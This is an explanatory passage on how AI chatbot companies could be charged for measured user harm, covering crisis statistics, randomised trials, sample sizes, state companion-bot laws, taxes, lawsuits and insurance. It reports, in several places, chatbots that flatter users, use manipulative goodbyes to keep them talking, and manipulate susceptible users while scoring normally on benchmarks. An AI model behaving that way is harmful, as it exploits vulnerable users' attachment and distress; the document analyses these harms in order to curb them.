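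The company would also have to notice the difference. In an A/B test with 10,000 people in each group, about 9,100 would stay with the flattering version and 9,000 with the other, a difference that is fairly easy to tell from chance. But the test would record about five crises with the flattering version and four with the other, which is too small a difference to tell from chance. A company that relies on ordinary product tests will therefore tend to choose the flattering version, even if nobody there wants to harm anyone. A large enough charge would give the company a reason to run bigger tests or look for warning signs that are more common than crises.

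The charge could apply only to harm that somebody measures. De Freitas and colleagues asked people to rate, from 0 to 100, how much the company behind each farewell deserved to be sued. The farewell in which the chatbot pretended to grab the user's arm scored 37. The one hinting that it had something more to say scored 17, the same as a neutral goodbye, so a count based on complaints would miss the tactic that worked best.

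## Measuring the harm an AI product does

Money can depend on a harm metric only if four conditions are met, and no measure of chatbot harm in use in 2026 meets all of them. Someone must define the harm clearly enough that two people reading the same conversation would usually agree on whether it counts. Someone must then count the cases. The count must be compared with what would have happened without the product, just as a shop needs to know which tracked sales its advertising caused. Finally, whoever counts the cases must not gain from a wrong total. Payment per sale failed this last condition because advertisers saved money by under-reporting sales.

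### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

The most quoted figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that in a given week 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent showed signs of unusually strong attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025) estimated that about 1.2 million of them showed suicidal intent. The groups overlap, so adding the percentages would count some people twice.

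These figures describe the state of ChatGPT's users but don't measure how much of their distress ChatGPT caused. A user who mentions a suicide plan counts the same whether the chatbot gives them a helpline number or encourages them. OpenAI also points out that emotional distress exists everywhere, so any product with enough users will have some in crisis.

The figures also depend heavily on the detector. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch more of the real cases, but it published no error rates, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 63 of every 100,000 users are really in crisis. The detector catches 50 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users, about 100 people. It reports 150 cases, or 0.15 per cent, and two-thirds of them are false alarms. If engineers then halved the rate of false alarms, the reported figure would fall by a third, and so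 would the bill of a company charged for each flagged user, although just as many users would be in crisis. Catching more of the real cases would raise the bill. OpenAI warned that its future measurements may not be comparable with those it has published, which would make them a poor basis for a charge that varies from year to year.

In October 2026 OpenAI published its first report on teenagers. They used ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2 per cent used it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). These figures measure use, and a few teenagers could be in serious trouble even if the average is low. OpenAI also reported that nearly half of teenagers paused or ended the chat within five minutes of a reminder to take a break, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告*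 (2026), which cites Reuters. OpenAI presented this as a sign that its safeguards work. But many chats end within any given five minutes, so measuring the reminder's effect would require a comparison with teenagers who didn't see one.

### Test scores in place of harm

A benchmark is a fixed set of test conversations with rules for scoring the model's answers. It has a clear advantage over a count of users in crisis, because a company controls how its model answers but not how people feel when they arrive. Anyone with access to the model can also run the benchmark before the product is released. In Baker's terms, a benchmark carries little risk but may be badly distorted, because good answers in a test don't guarantee that users come to no harm.

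OpenAI's figures for its October 2025 update allow a comparison between a benchmark and other measures. The test scores come from more than 1,000 difficult conversations on each of three topics. OpenAI reported the share of answers that met its standards, and the table gives failure rates instead.

| Topic | Failures on OpenAI's test, before and after | Fall on the test | Estimated fall in real use | Fall in bad answers, judged by clinicians |
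|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 73% → 8% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% → 9% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 3% | 94% | 80% | 42% |

The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, and the other columns compare it with an earlier version of GPT-5, so part of the gap may come from the different starting points. Every column shows an improvement. But a charge based on the test score would have rewarded OpenAI for cutting bad answers on emotional reliance by 94 per cent, although its own estimate for real conversations was 80 per cent.

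The clinicians also disagreed with one another, reaching the same verdict on whether an answer was acceptable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. A company fined for each bad answer would contest many of the fines.

Once a company's income depends on a benchmark, it has a reason to train its model on conversations that resemble the test. Even without such training, Williams and colleagues' chatbots manipulated easily swayed users and still often scored normally on standard tests. Outside testers can reduce this problem by keeping their questions secret. For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the Youth AI Safety Institute of the child-safety group Common Sense Media put more than 4,000 prompts to ChatGPT before and after OpenAI launched a mode for teenagers in August 2026. The chatbot reliably refused explicit sexual role-play, but some protections got worse under the new mode, and the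 testers rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18.

### Surveys and reported incidents

Surveys can pick up things missing from a company's logs, such as whether someone has stopped seeing friends. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults chosen to match the census. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year (4 per cent did so every day). Most of these users had used a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, while 5 per cent had used an app made for companionship. A survey can therefore find users that a count limited to companion apps would miss. But surveys rely on people to notice and admit what is happening to them, and the answers can change with the wording of the questions.

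Incident reports describe individual cases in detail but can't show how often a harm happens. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. When nobody else knows about such conversations, the chatbot's part in a death comes to light only if someone finds them. Databases that collect incidents from news stories and lawsuits will miss the cases that nobody finds. They also grow when journalists take an interest, so a company could be charged more in the month after a famous lawsuit even if it had changed nothing. Incident reports are better for discovering kinds of harm that nobody had thought to count.

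### Why distressed users distort the count

People may seek out chatbots because they are already lonely or unwell. Researchers call this selection, and it can make a harmless product look dangerous. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that one group of companion users was markedly lonelier than comparable students, but this doesn't show whether the companions made them lonely. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained AI companionship predicted lower well-being through less contact with other people, but something else, such as a divorce or a lost job, could have both led people to the companion and made them unhappy.

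Selection can also hide harm. Suppose 0.15 per cent of the general population is in crisis in a given week, and compare two hypothetical products.

| | Companion app | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Users in crisis | 0.40% | 0.12% |
| The same people without the product | 0.45% | 0.08% |
| Compared with the general population | Looks harmful | Looks safe |
| Real effect per 100,000 users | 50 fewer in crisis | 40 more in crisis |

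The companion app helps a few of the unhappy people it attracts, while the office assistant attracts people with steady jobs and harms a few of them. A charge on the raw count would cost the companion app's maker more than three times as much per user as the office assistant's, and would give it a reason to turn unhappy people away. The app could do that by refusing to discuss anything personal, and the count would fall whether or not those people found help elsewhere.

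### What the randomised trials found

Random assignment deals with selection bias here, as it does in an advertising holdout test. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran the best-known trial of a chatbot's effect on its users, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic, making nine groups. Before and after the four weeks, they measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

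The results that drew most attention are the ones on heavy use, and these don't come from the random assignment.

| Comparison | Result | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Voice against text | Slightly less loneliness, dependence and problematic use with voice | Random assignment, adjusted for time spent |
| Personal topics against free choice | Slightly more loneliness, less dependence | Random assignment, adjusted for time spent |
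| More daily use against less | More loneliness, dependence and problematic use, less contact with people | Correlation only |
| End of the trial against the start | Slightly less loneliness, less contact with people | No group without a chatbot |

Participants chose how long to talk, so those who talked longest may have been the ones whose lives were getting lonelier. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) sets out the plan that OpenAI and MIT registered before the trial, in which both questions concerned voice and topic. Even the heaviest use was fairly light by most standards. Participants averaged a little over five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes.

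Even the comparison between voice and text is imperfect, because Fang and colleagues compared people who spent equal time with the chatbot. People with the expressive voice typically talked for 6.2 minutes a day, and those with text typed for 4.4. At six minutes a day, the adjustment therefore compares ordinary voice users with text users who were keener than most of their group, which brings back some of the selection that random assignment had removed.

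The trial can't establish whether ChatGPT made people lonelier or less lonely, since everyone used it. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain the changes they saw over the four weeks. In a trial with students, reported in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), loneliness fell over the semester both among those who had an AI mental health app and among those who did not, though it fell faster with the app. Without the second group, the app would have seemed to cause the whole drop, including the part that came from students settling in.

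#### Later trials

Kirk and colleagues, who work partly for the UK government's AI Security Institute, altered the inner workings of Meta's Llama 3.1 to make it behave more like a friend or more like an impersonal tool. They randomly assigned 2,028 adults to talk to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

People with the friendlier versions were 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended than people with the colder versions, and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Their emotional and social health was no better or worse. Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they treat as an early sign of dependence. They expect one more person to show this pattern for every 23 given a friendlier version instead of a colder one.

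That figure, the "number needed to harm", is close to what a harm charge would need, because it is a rate the product caused and is easy to convert into a number of people. At one in 23, a company that made its chatbot friendlier for a million users would expect about 43,000 more of them to show the pattern. But the pattern is a warning sign, and most of those people might never suffer for it. The figure would also be different if the comparison were with no chatbot instead of a colder one. Kirk and colleagues did have 1,506 people who talked to the chatbot only once, which is closer to that comparison, but they hadn't assigned people at random between that study and the longer one.

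Taking the chatbot away gets closer to the right comparison. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks, and few of their conversations were about relationships.

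People who gave up ChatGPT for two weeks became less lonely than those who didn't, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and met more people face to face. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues things they would normally have asked ChatGPT. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the ban ended. Their mood and general well-being didn't change measurably. If the result is right, ChatGPT has a small effect on loneliness that searching the logs for signs of distress would miss, because the conversations are about things like recipes and spreadsheets.

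The trial has several limitations. Zhao and colleagues designed it to detect effects at least three times as large as the one they found, and a small effect that is barely statistically significant is often an overestimate. About 26 per cent of the one-day group dropped out, against 14 per cent of the two-week group. Participants knew which group they were in, and the two-week group could earn $80 for staying away from AI while the others earned under $6. The trial excluded anyone unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week, probably including some of the most dependent users.

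*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes another trial, in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

These trials suggest that the average effect of a few weeks with a chatbot is small and that its direction depends on the comparison. They provide very little evidence about suicidal crises, which are too rare to measure among a few hundred or a few thousand volunteers.

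### How many users a test needs

A standard rule gives the number of people needed in each group to detect a change in how often something happens:

n ≈ 16p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the usual rate and d is the size of the change. The 16 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change of that size, with a 5 per cent risk of seeing one that isn't there. Suppose a company wants to know whether a safety update has cut the rate of suicidal conversations by a fifth, from OpenAI's 0.15 per cent to 0.12 per cent. Then d is 0.0003, and

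n ≈ 16 × 0.0015 × 0.9985 / 0.0003² ≈ 270,000

| Usual rate | People per group to detect a 20% fall | People per group to detect a 50% fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 270,000 | 43,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 million | 640,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 40 million | 6.4 million |

In every row, detecting a 20% fall takes about 400 cases in the group without the update, and the rarer the harm, the more people it takes to produce that many cases.

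OpenAI could easily run the test in the top row by giving an update to a random half of a few million users first. It mentioned no such group in its October 2025 post, so other changes over the same weeks may explain part of the 65 per cent fall it estimated in bad answers on suicide. The 20 per cent test in the bottom row would need 80 million people, a tenth of ChatGPT's weekly users at the time. Running a test for longer produces more cases, but the gain is smaller if the same people are in crisis week after week.

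Small deployers have too few users to measure harm reliably. An app with 20,000 users would expect about 30 suicidal conversations a week at OpenAI's rate. If it tested an update on half its users and the update halved their rate, it would expect about 15 cases in one group and seven or eight in the other, a gap that chance produces quite often. A simple count would be nearly as unreliable, because chance alone would move the weekly total between about 19 and 41. At $1,000 a case, the app's charge could double from one week to another without any change in the product. Deployers that use the same model could pool their cases, as large publishers pool the risk of failed advertisements. The pooled figure would be informative about the model, but it would hide a deployer that had set the model up badly.

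The rarest disasters can't be measured by comparing groups of users. If a harm affects one user in ten million, detecting a 20 per cent fall takes 4 billion people in each group, or roughly everyone alive across the two. Evidence on such harms has to come from investigating individual cases, or from warning signs common enough to count, such as how often a model gives dangerous help when testers ask for it.

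### Who could hold the count

The company has the conversation logs, and under a harm charge it would gain from counting fewer harms, as employers gain from recording fewer injuries to their own workers. By September 2026 twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). All twelve require companies to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) sets out what three of the states will require companies to disclose.

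| State | What the company must disclose | Where | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Crisis referrals in the previous year, and its safety protocols | To the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which publishes the data | Every year from 1 July 2027 |
| Oregon | Crisis referrals and its safety protocols | On a public website | By 31 December each year, under a law in force from 1 January 2027 |
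| Washington | Crisis referrals in the previous year, and its safety protocols | On its website and in its app | Under a law in force from 1 January 2027 |

A crisis referral is a message that directs a user to a helpline, so these laws count something the chatbot did right. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 users in crisis, and one detects and refers 900 of them while the other detects and refers 300. The careless company would report a third as many referrals and pay a third as much under a charge based on that number. California requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts, but a Daily Journal article points out that the law doesn't specify which methods qualify.

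An earlier draft of California's law came closer to measuring harm. According to a California Legislature analysis, it would have made companies report how often users showed suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. The second count is a much better basis for a charge, because it depends less on who the users are. The draft also required regular independent third-party audits. The final law left out both counts and the audits.

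Which companies have to count at all depends on how the law defines a companion chatbot. Gluck notes that California's and Washington's definitions may cover general assistants, because they are based on what a chatbot can do. Oregon's law covers only chatbots that build a relationship by remembering users, raising emotional subjects unprompted and keeping up a personal conversation. Most of the people in Kirk and colleagues' survey who sought companionship from AI used a general chatbot, so a narrow definition could miss most of this use. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that technology companies are trying to have safety rules written so that some of their main products are exempt.

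Outsiders can sometimes get a company's records. Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports that several states subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 as part of an investigation into the safety of its users. Subpoenas can reveal what happened in the past, but they would be a slow and expensive way to produce a yearly measure of harm. Reading the logs is also a large job. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review. A total that depends on people reading conversations would leave out any harm in the conversations they didn't have time to read.

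An auditor could check a company's count by planting test conversations, which would avoid reading many private ones. Suppose the auditor uses ordinary accounts to hold 200 scripted conversations with clear signs of a crisis, and the company's system counts 150 of them. The system is catching about three-quarters of such cases, so if the company reports 900 real ones, the auditor divides by 0.75 and charges it for 1,200. A company that made its detector less sensitive would report fewer cases but face a larger correction, so it would gain nothing by under-reporting, for much the same reason that an advertiser gains nothing by it under conversion-optimised bidding. The auditor would also have to read a sample of the flagged conversations to correct for false alarms.

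The planted conversations have to resemble real ones, which is hard to achieve. When Common Sense Media's testers discussed suicide, self-harm and eating disorders on more than a dozen new teenage accounts, the linked parent accounts received no alerts. OpenAI objected that alerts can take hours to start working after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have ended before then. Common Sense Media answered that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough. According to 凤凰网, the only accounts that triggered alerts had weeks of conversations about sensitive subjects. An auditor would therefore have to run its accounts for weeks before using them, and a company that identified those accounts could treat them with special care.

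## Ways to make AI companies pay for measured harm

People harmed by an AI product can't bargain with its maker the way advertisers bargain with platforms over clicks and sales, so someone else has to make the company pay. That could be a tax authority, a court, an insurer or a customer large enough to set terms.

The cost also has to be a deduction from some other income:

income = margin per hour × hours of use − charge per harm × harms

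If the first term were missing, the company would do best with no users, since an unused product harms nobody.

Suppose a company can launch a chatbot in one of two designs. The plain one answers the user's question and stops. The sticky one flatters users and, when they say goodbye, hints that it has one more thing to tell them. The company makes 5 cents on each hour of use.

| | Plain design | Sticky design |
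|---|---|---|
| Hours of use | 100 million | 130 million |
| Serious harms | 200 | 650 |
| Profit with no charge | $5.0m | $6.5m |
| Profit with a charge of $5,000 per harm | $4.0m | $3.25m |
| Profit with a levy of 1 cent per hour | $4.0m | $5.2m |
| Profit with a levy of 4 cents per hour | $1.0m | $1.3m |

Without a charge, the sticky design earns $1.5 million more than the plain design and causes 450 more harms. A charge above about $3,330 per harm ($1.5 million divided by 450) makes the plain design more profitable. If only half the harms are counted, the charge has to exceed about $6,670 per counted harm.

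The one-cent levy costs the plain design $1 million, as the harm charge does, but the sticky design still earns more. Its 30 million extra hours remain profitable until the levy reaches 5 cents an hour, at which point neither design earns anything.

Doubling the charge makes up for missed cases only if the count misses the same share under both designs. Suppose the count includes 160 of the plain design's 200 harms but only 160 of the sticky design's 650, because people who grow attached to a chatbot rarely complain about it. The company then owes the same for either design, so no charge, however large, would give it a reason to choose the plain one.

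Four routes could carry a charge, and they differ in who does the counting.

| Route | Who counts | Who pays first | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | The company, checked by an auditor | Whichever company the law names | The government |
| Court damages | A judge or jury, case by case | Whichever company the court finds responsible | The injured person, or a state that sues |
| Insurance premium | The insurer, from claims and tests | The policyholder | The insurer, which pays successful claims |
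| Contract penalty | The customer, or its auditor | The seller | The customer |

### Taxes on use and taxes on harm

Governments already tax online companies by volume. Chicago charges social media companies 50 cents a month for every active user beyond the first 100,000. WTTW News' *Johnson's Proposed Budget Spends $66.2M* (2026) reports that the city expects $48.6 million from the tax this year, nearly 57 per cent more than it first forecast. At $6 per user per year, that is about 8 million taxed users, roughly three times the city's population, because each company counts its users separately and one person can use several platforms.

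The mayor justified the tax by citing social media's effect on mental health, and his proposed budget gives $41 million to the public health department, which plans to reopen a mental health clinic. The revenue may help people harmed by social media, but the amount a company owes doesn't depend on harm. A person who opens an app once a month costs the company the same 50 cents as one who uses it compulsively. If the company's margin is 5 cents per hour of use, it loses money on anyone who uses the app for less than ten hours a month, which gives it a reason to turn light users into heavy ones.

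Illinois plans to introduce two similar taxes on 1 January 2027, according to WTTW News' *Tech Group Sues Illinois Over Social Media, Digital Ad Taxes* (2026). A social media company with at least a million users in the state will owe $165,000 a month, plus 50 cents for each further user. The other tax takes 10 per cent of receipts from digital advertising in Illinois. A tax on receipts works much like the hourly levy in the example. If the chatbot earned 20 cents an hour from advertisements and cost 15 cents to run, the tax would take 2 cents and leave a profit of 3 cents an hour, so the sticky design would still earn more.

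These taxes may not last. On 14 August 2026 the Maryland Tax Court struck down that state's tax on digital advertising, the first in the country. CalTax's *Court Strikes Down Maryland’s Digital Advertising Tax* (2026) gives the rates as 2.5 to 10 per cent of a company's digital advertising revenue, rising with its worldwide revenue. The court objected to tying the rate to worldwide revenue and found that the tax broke a federal law against discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce, according to Alston & Bird's *Maryland Tax Court Invalidates Digital Advertising Gross Revenues Tax* (2026). A taxpayers' group argues in Talamonti's *Maryland ruling may impact new Illinois taxes* (2026) that Illinois has made the same mistake by taxing digital advertisements and not traditional ones. TaxProf Blog's *Maryland Digital Ad Tax Rulings Shift Debate to What Comes Next* (2026) notes that Utah and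 Washington have passed similar laws. NetChoice, a technology trade group, is suing both Illinois and Chicago, and the next hearing in the Chicago case is on 8 December. A harm tax that applied only to chatbots might also be challenged as discriminatory. Taxing every product that causes the same injury would be easier to defend but much harder to administer.

A levy on volume can still reduce harm by reducing use. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, note that companies may pass a tax on to customers, and that higher prices discourage the taxed activity. A free chatbot, however, has no price to raise. A levy that cut use of the sticky design by a tenth would prevent about 65 harms, while changing the design would prevent 450.

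Most proposals for taxing AI have other purposes. Faivre and Cen describe a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would impose a one-time tax, based on shares, on large AI companies to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly wants technology firms to pay into a fund for workers, infrastructure and the environment. Virginia's lawmakers have approved a tax tied to data centres' electricity use. None of these measures would charge a company more if its chatbot harmed more of its users.

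The tax system still has practical advantages, because tax authorities already collect money and audit accounts, and the US Congress can pass some tax laws by a simple majority when other bills need more votes. But an auditor who can check an electricity meter would need very different skills to check a count of people in crisis. Faivre and Cen suggest tax credits for firms that meet safety benchmarks. These would be easier to administer, but companies can train their models specifically to do well on the benchmarks.

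*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) suggests that an AI company pay a deposit in advance and get it back with interest after a set period if its model has caused no safety problems. In the example, an all-or-nothing refund would give the company no reason to avoid the sticky design, because both designs harm somebody and it would lose the deposit either way. A refund that shrank by $5,000 for each harm would have the same effect as the charge in the table, and the government would already hold the money if the company went bankrupt.

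### Damages in court

In a lawsuit, the court asks whether the product caused one person's injury, which is the question of incremental effect applied to a single case. The court doesn't need a count of everyone harmed.

No court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by 25 October 2026, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a survey of court records on an app maker's website. Many cases are under way. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes one in which a mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida has also sued OpenAI, and that courts have refused to give chatbots the protection of Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Eight more states filed coordinated suits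 against OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of the claims resemble those that Meta settled with states in August.

The cost that a company should expect from lawsuits, for each person it harms, is

share of cases that end in payment × average payment

If one case in a hundred ends in a payment of $500,000, each harm costs the company $5,000 on average, which is enough to make the plain design more profitable. If only one in a thousand does, the average is $500, and the sticky design is clearly more profitable. A large verdict therefore changes little if most families never learn what the chatbot wrote or can't afford a lawyer. A state can sue on behalf of many residents, but a settlement for a fixed sum doesn't increase if the company causes more harm. Such a settlement affects the company's next design only if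 it comes with conditions or the company expects to be sued again.

Lawsuits can also discourage companies from finding out what went wrong. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) warns that firms and their insurers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and may bury an investigation's findings because they could prove negligence. The report is about AI insurance, and its lead author works for a company that sells it. If a company stopped studying its users' distress for this reason, it would weaken any charge for harm that relied on its records.

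### Insurance premiums

An insurer has a better reason than the AI company to count correctly. If it expects too few claims, it loses money, and if it expects too many, it loses customers to a rival. Trout and colleagues give a formula for the premium, which in simplified form is

premium = (cost per harm × harms per hour × hours × adjustments) / (1 − insurer's profit margin)

The adjustments account for the system's safeguards, the industry that uses it and the risk that many customers will file claims at once. The table leaves out these adjustments and assumes that the insurer expects to pay $5,000 per harm and keeps a fifth of each premium. It shows how much the chatbot company would have left, depending on what the insurer knows.

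| How the insurer sets the price | Plain design: premium and remaining profit | Sticky design: premium and remaining profit |
|---|---|---|
| By each design's own rate of harm | $1.25m, leaving $3.75m | $4.06m, leaving $2.44m |
| By one average rate per hour | $2.31m, leaving $2.69m | $3.00m, leaving $3.50m |

In the second row, the premium is in effect a tax on volume. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) accepts that insurers may be able to price the risks of the most advanced AI only crudely, but argues that crude premiums would still limit how widely companies deploy their products, though they might do little to make companies more careful. That would help if competition for market share is pushing companies to deploy too fast, but it wouldn't persuade them to drop the sticky design.

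Trout and colleagues think insurers can do better by testing each system. Ordinary tests estimate how often it fails in normal use, and attempts to break it show how badly it can fail. Insurers of nuclear plants already vary premiums by up to about 40 per cent according to engineers' safety reports. Premiums based on tests of AI systems would favour the plain design only if insurers tested for flattery and clingy replies to goodbyes as well as wrong answers and leaked data.

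Some companies sell insurance for AI risks. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 26 insurance products and exclusions. One policy, from the company that employs Trout, covers up to $50 million. Armilla raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026, and a policy for small businesses followed in March. Other insurers have been withdrawing. Since 1 January, American insurers that use standard industry forms have been able to add a clause excluding generative AI from general liability policies, and W. R. Berkley has filed a much broader exclusion. Regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of such exclusion forms when Trout and colleagues wrote.

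Leung and colleagues worked mainly from public descriptions of the policies, so insurers might handle real claims differently. The risks that the most products claim to cover include copyright infringement, invented answers, leaked data and tampered training data, which are mostly business losses. Premiums reflect only harm that policyholders are legally liable for. Someone who slowly loses touch with friends because of a chatbot probably couldn't win a claim, so that harm wouldn't raise premiums. If courts find chatbot companies liable for injuries, premiums should rise with the verdicts.

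### Penalties in contracts

A customer can write a charge for measured harm into its contract with an AI company. Since 2018, Munich Re has insured companies that guarantee their AI's performance to customers, and Armilla offers a product warranty that sellers use to win business. These guarantees concern the customer's own losses, as do Salesforce's and Fin's policies of not charging for some failed conversations.

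A public body is more likely to care about the user. Suppose a school district pays $10 a year for each of 50,000 pupils to use a chatbot, or $500,000 in all. It will see too few serious harms to measure a rate, so it hires an auditor to hold 200 scripted conversations in which a pupil shows signs of a crisis, and withholds $2,000 for each one that the chatbot handles badly. A seller that fails 30 of them loses $60,000. Because the penalty depends on the chatbot's answers instead of the pupils' health, the district doesn't have to decide what caused a pupil's distress.

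Trout and colleagues also want governments to recognise private safety standards in their purchasing rules. Both approaches apply only to the products that public bodies buy. A school's contract doesn't cover a teenager who talks to a companion app at home, and an ordinary subscriber can't negotiate their own contract.

### Splitting the cost between developer and deployer

A model can flatter people because of how its developer trained it or how a deployer set it up. In an invented case, a deployer's chatbot causes 450 avoidable harms a year, and the charge is $5,000 each. The developer could prevent 300 of them by retraining the model for $1 million, and the deployer could prevent the other 150 by changing the chatbot's settings for $200,000.

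| Who pays the charge | Does the developer retrain? | Does the deployer change its settings? |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer pays all | No, it would save nothing itself | Yes, it saves $750,000 |
| Each pays half | No, it would save only $750,000 | Yes, it saves $375,000 |
| Each pays the full amount | Yes, it saves $1.5m | Yes, it saves $750,000 |

Retraining costs $1 million and prevents $1.5 million in charges, so it is worthwhile for the two companies together. If they split the charges equally, however, the developer saves only $750,000 by retraining, which is less than it costs. Charging each company the full amount would give the developer enough reason to retrain, but the two would then pay twice the intended amount for any remaining harm, which could drive a fairly safe product off the market. The deployer could instead pay the developer to retrain, or threaten to switch models. A small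 firm has little chance of doing either, because three developers supply more than 80 per cent of the business market.

The split matters less for a widely used model. If ten similar deployers used it, retraining would save the developer $7.5 million even with an equal split. Faivre and Cen generally advise placing a tax close to the customer when harm grows with use and customers can choose something safer. When the harm is hard to reverse, as with the unrestricted release of a powerful model without safeguards, they advise taxing the earlier activity.

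Insurers, however, may exclude losses caused by the underlying model from deployers' policies. Trout and colleagues recommend this because one fault in a popular model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. To decide whose fault a loss was, an investigator might rerun the conversation on the model without the deployer's instructions and software. That requires detailed logs, and without them the deployer could be left with a loss that neither its insurer nor the developer will cover.

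European law removes some of this difficulty for the injured person. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and covers medically recognised damage to mental health as well as physical injury. The injured person has to show that the product was defective, but not that its maker was careless. If a deployer's product is defective because the AI model in it is defective, the person can claim the full amount from either the deployer or the model's developer, and the two companies divide the cost between themselves.

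### Objections

Companies may treat the charge as a fee, as Faivre and Cen acknowledge. At $3,000 per harm, the company in the first example would pay $1.95 million, keep the sticky design and still earn $150,000 more than with the plain one. A charge can also remove a moral restraint. When the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had day-care centres in Haifa fine parents for collecting their children late, late collections roughly doubled and stayed high after the fines ended. Some employees of AI companies object to harmful designs on principle, as Google's search managers objected to trying to increase the number of queries, and a manager could answer that the company has paid for the damage.

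Companies already face such a fee, though, and for most harms it is close to zero. Raising it until the sticky design is no longer profitable removes the commercial argument those employees face. The objection is stronger against schemes in which payment buys permission. Bornstein and Bedi describe one proposal in which companies that obtain a private safety certificate would gain protection from lawsuits over misuse of their products. A harm charge needn't offer that protection, and a government can ban the worst conduct and charge for the rest. Faivre and Cen also doubt that taxes suit harms to people's rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

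#### Disasters that cost more than the company is worth

Charges and damages have much less effect on a company that can't pay them. Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, went bankrupt in October 2026. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) reports that it had faced several lawsuits over the deaths of minors and was also struggling for revenue.

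Suppose a firm worth $10 million has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 million a year. The firm can't lose more than its $10 million, so its expected loss is $10,000 a year, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. If the law made it buy insurance with a $50 million limit, the expected claims would be $50,000 a year, still only a twentieth of the expected damage.

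For the largest disasters, Trout and colleagues suggest that developers insure one another through a jointly owned fund, with governments covering losses larger than the fund can pay. This would compensate more victims, but it would make developers more careful only if the fund could inspect its members and charge the riskier ones more. A government guarantee also weakens the incentive unless the government charges for it. A deposit paid in advance ensures the money exists, but a firm worth $10 million can't deposit $1 billion. Nobody can measure the rate of such rare events either, so a harm charge is unsuitable for them, and safety requirements before release are more promising.

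#### Turning away people at risk

A user who spends ten hours a month with the chatbot in the first example brings the company $6 a year. If the company had to pay $5,000 for each counted harm, it would lose money on average on any such user whose chance of a counted harm was above 0.12 per cent a year, or about one in 830. This would give it a strong reason to exclude people who mention depression, including any whom the chatbot was helping.

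Companies may be right to keep some people out, such as children from a romantic companion app. For others, the charge could apply only to harms above the number expected among similar people who don't use the product. If 45 crises were expected among 10,000 similar non-users and 40 of the chatbot's 10,000 users had one, the company would owe nothing. The company would gain from overstating its users' risk, so someone else would have to set the expected number. Doing so takes very good health records or much larger randomised trials than researchers have run so far.

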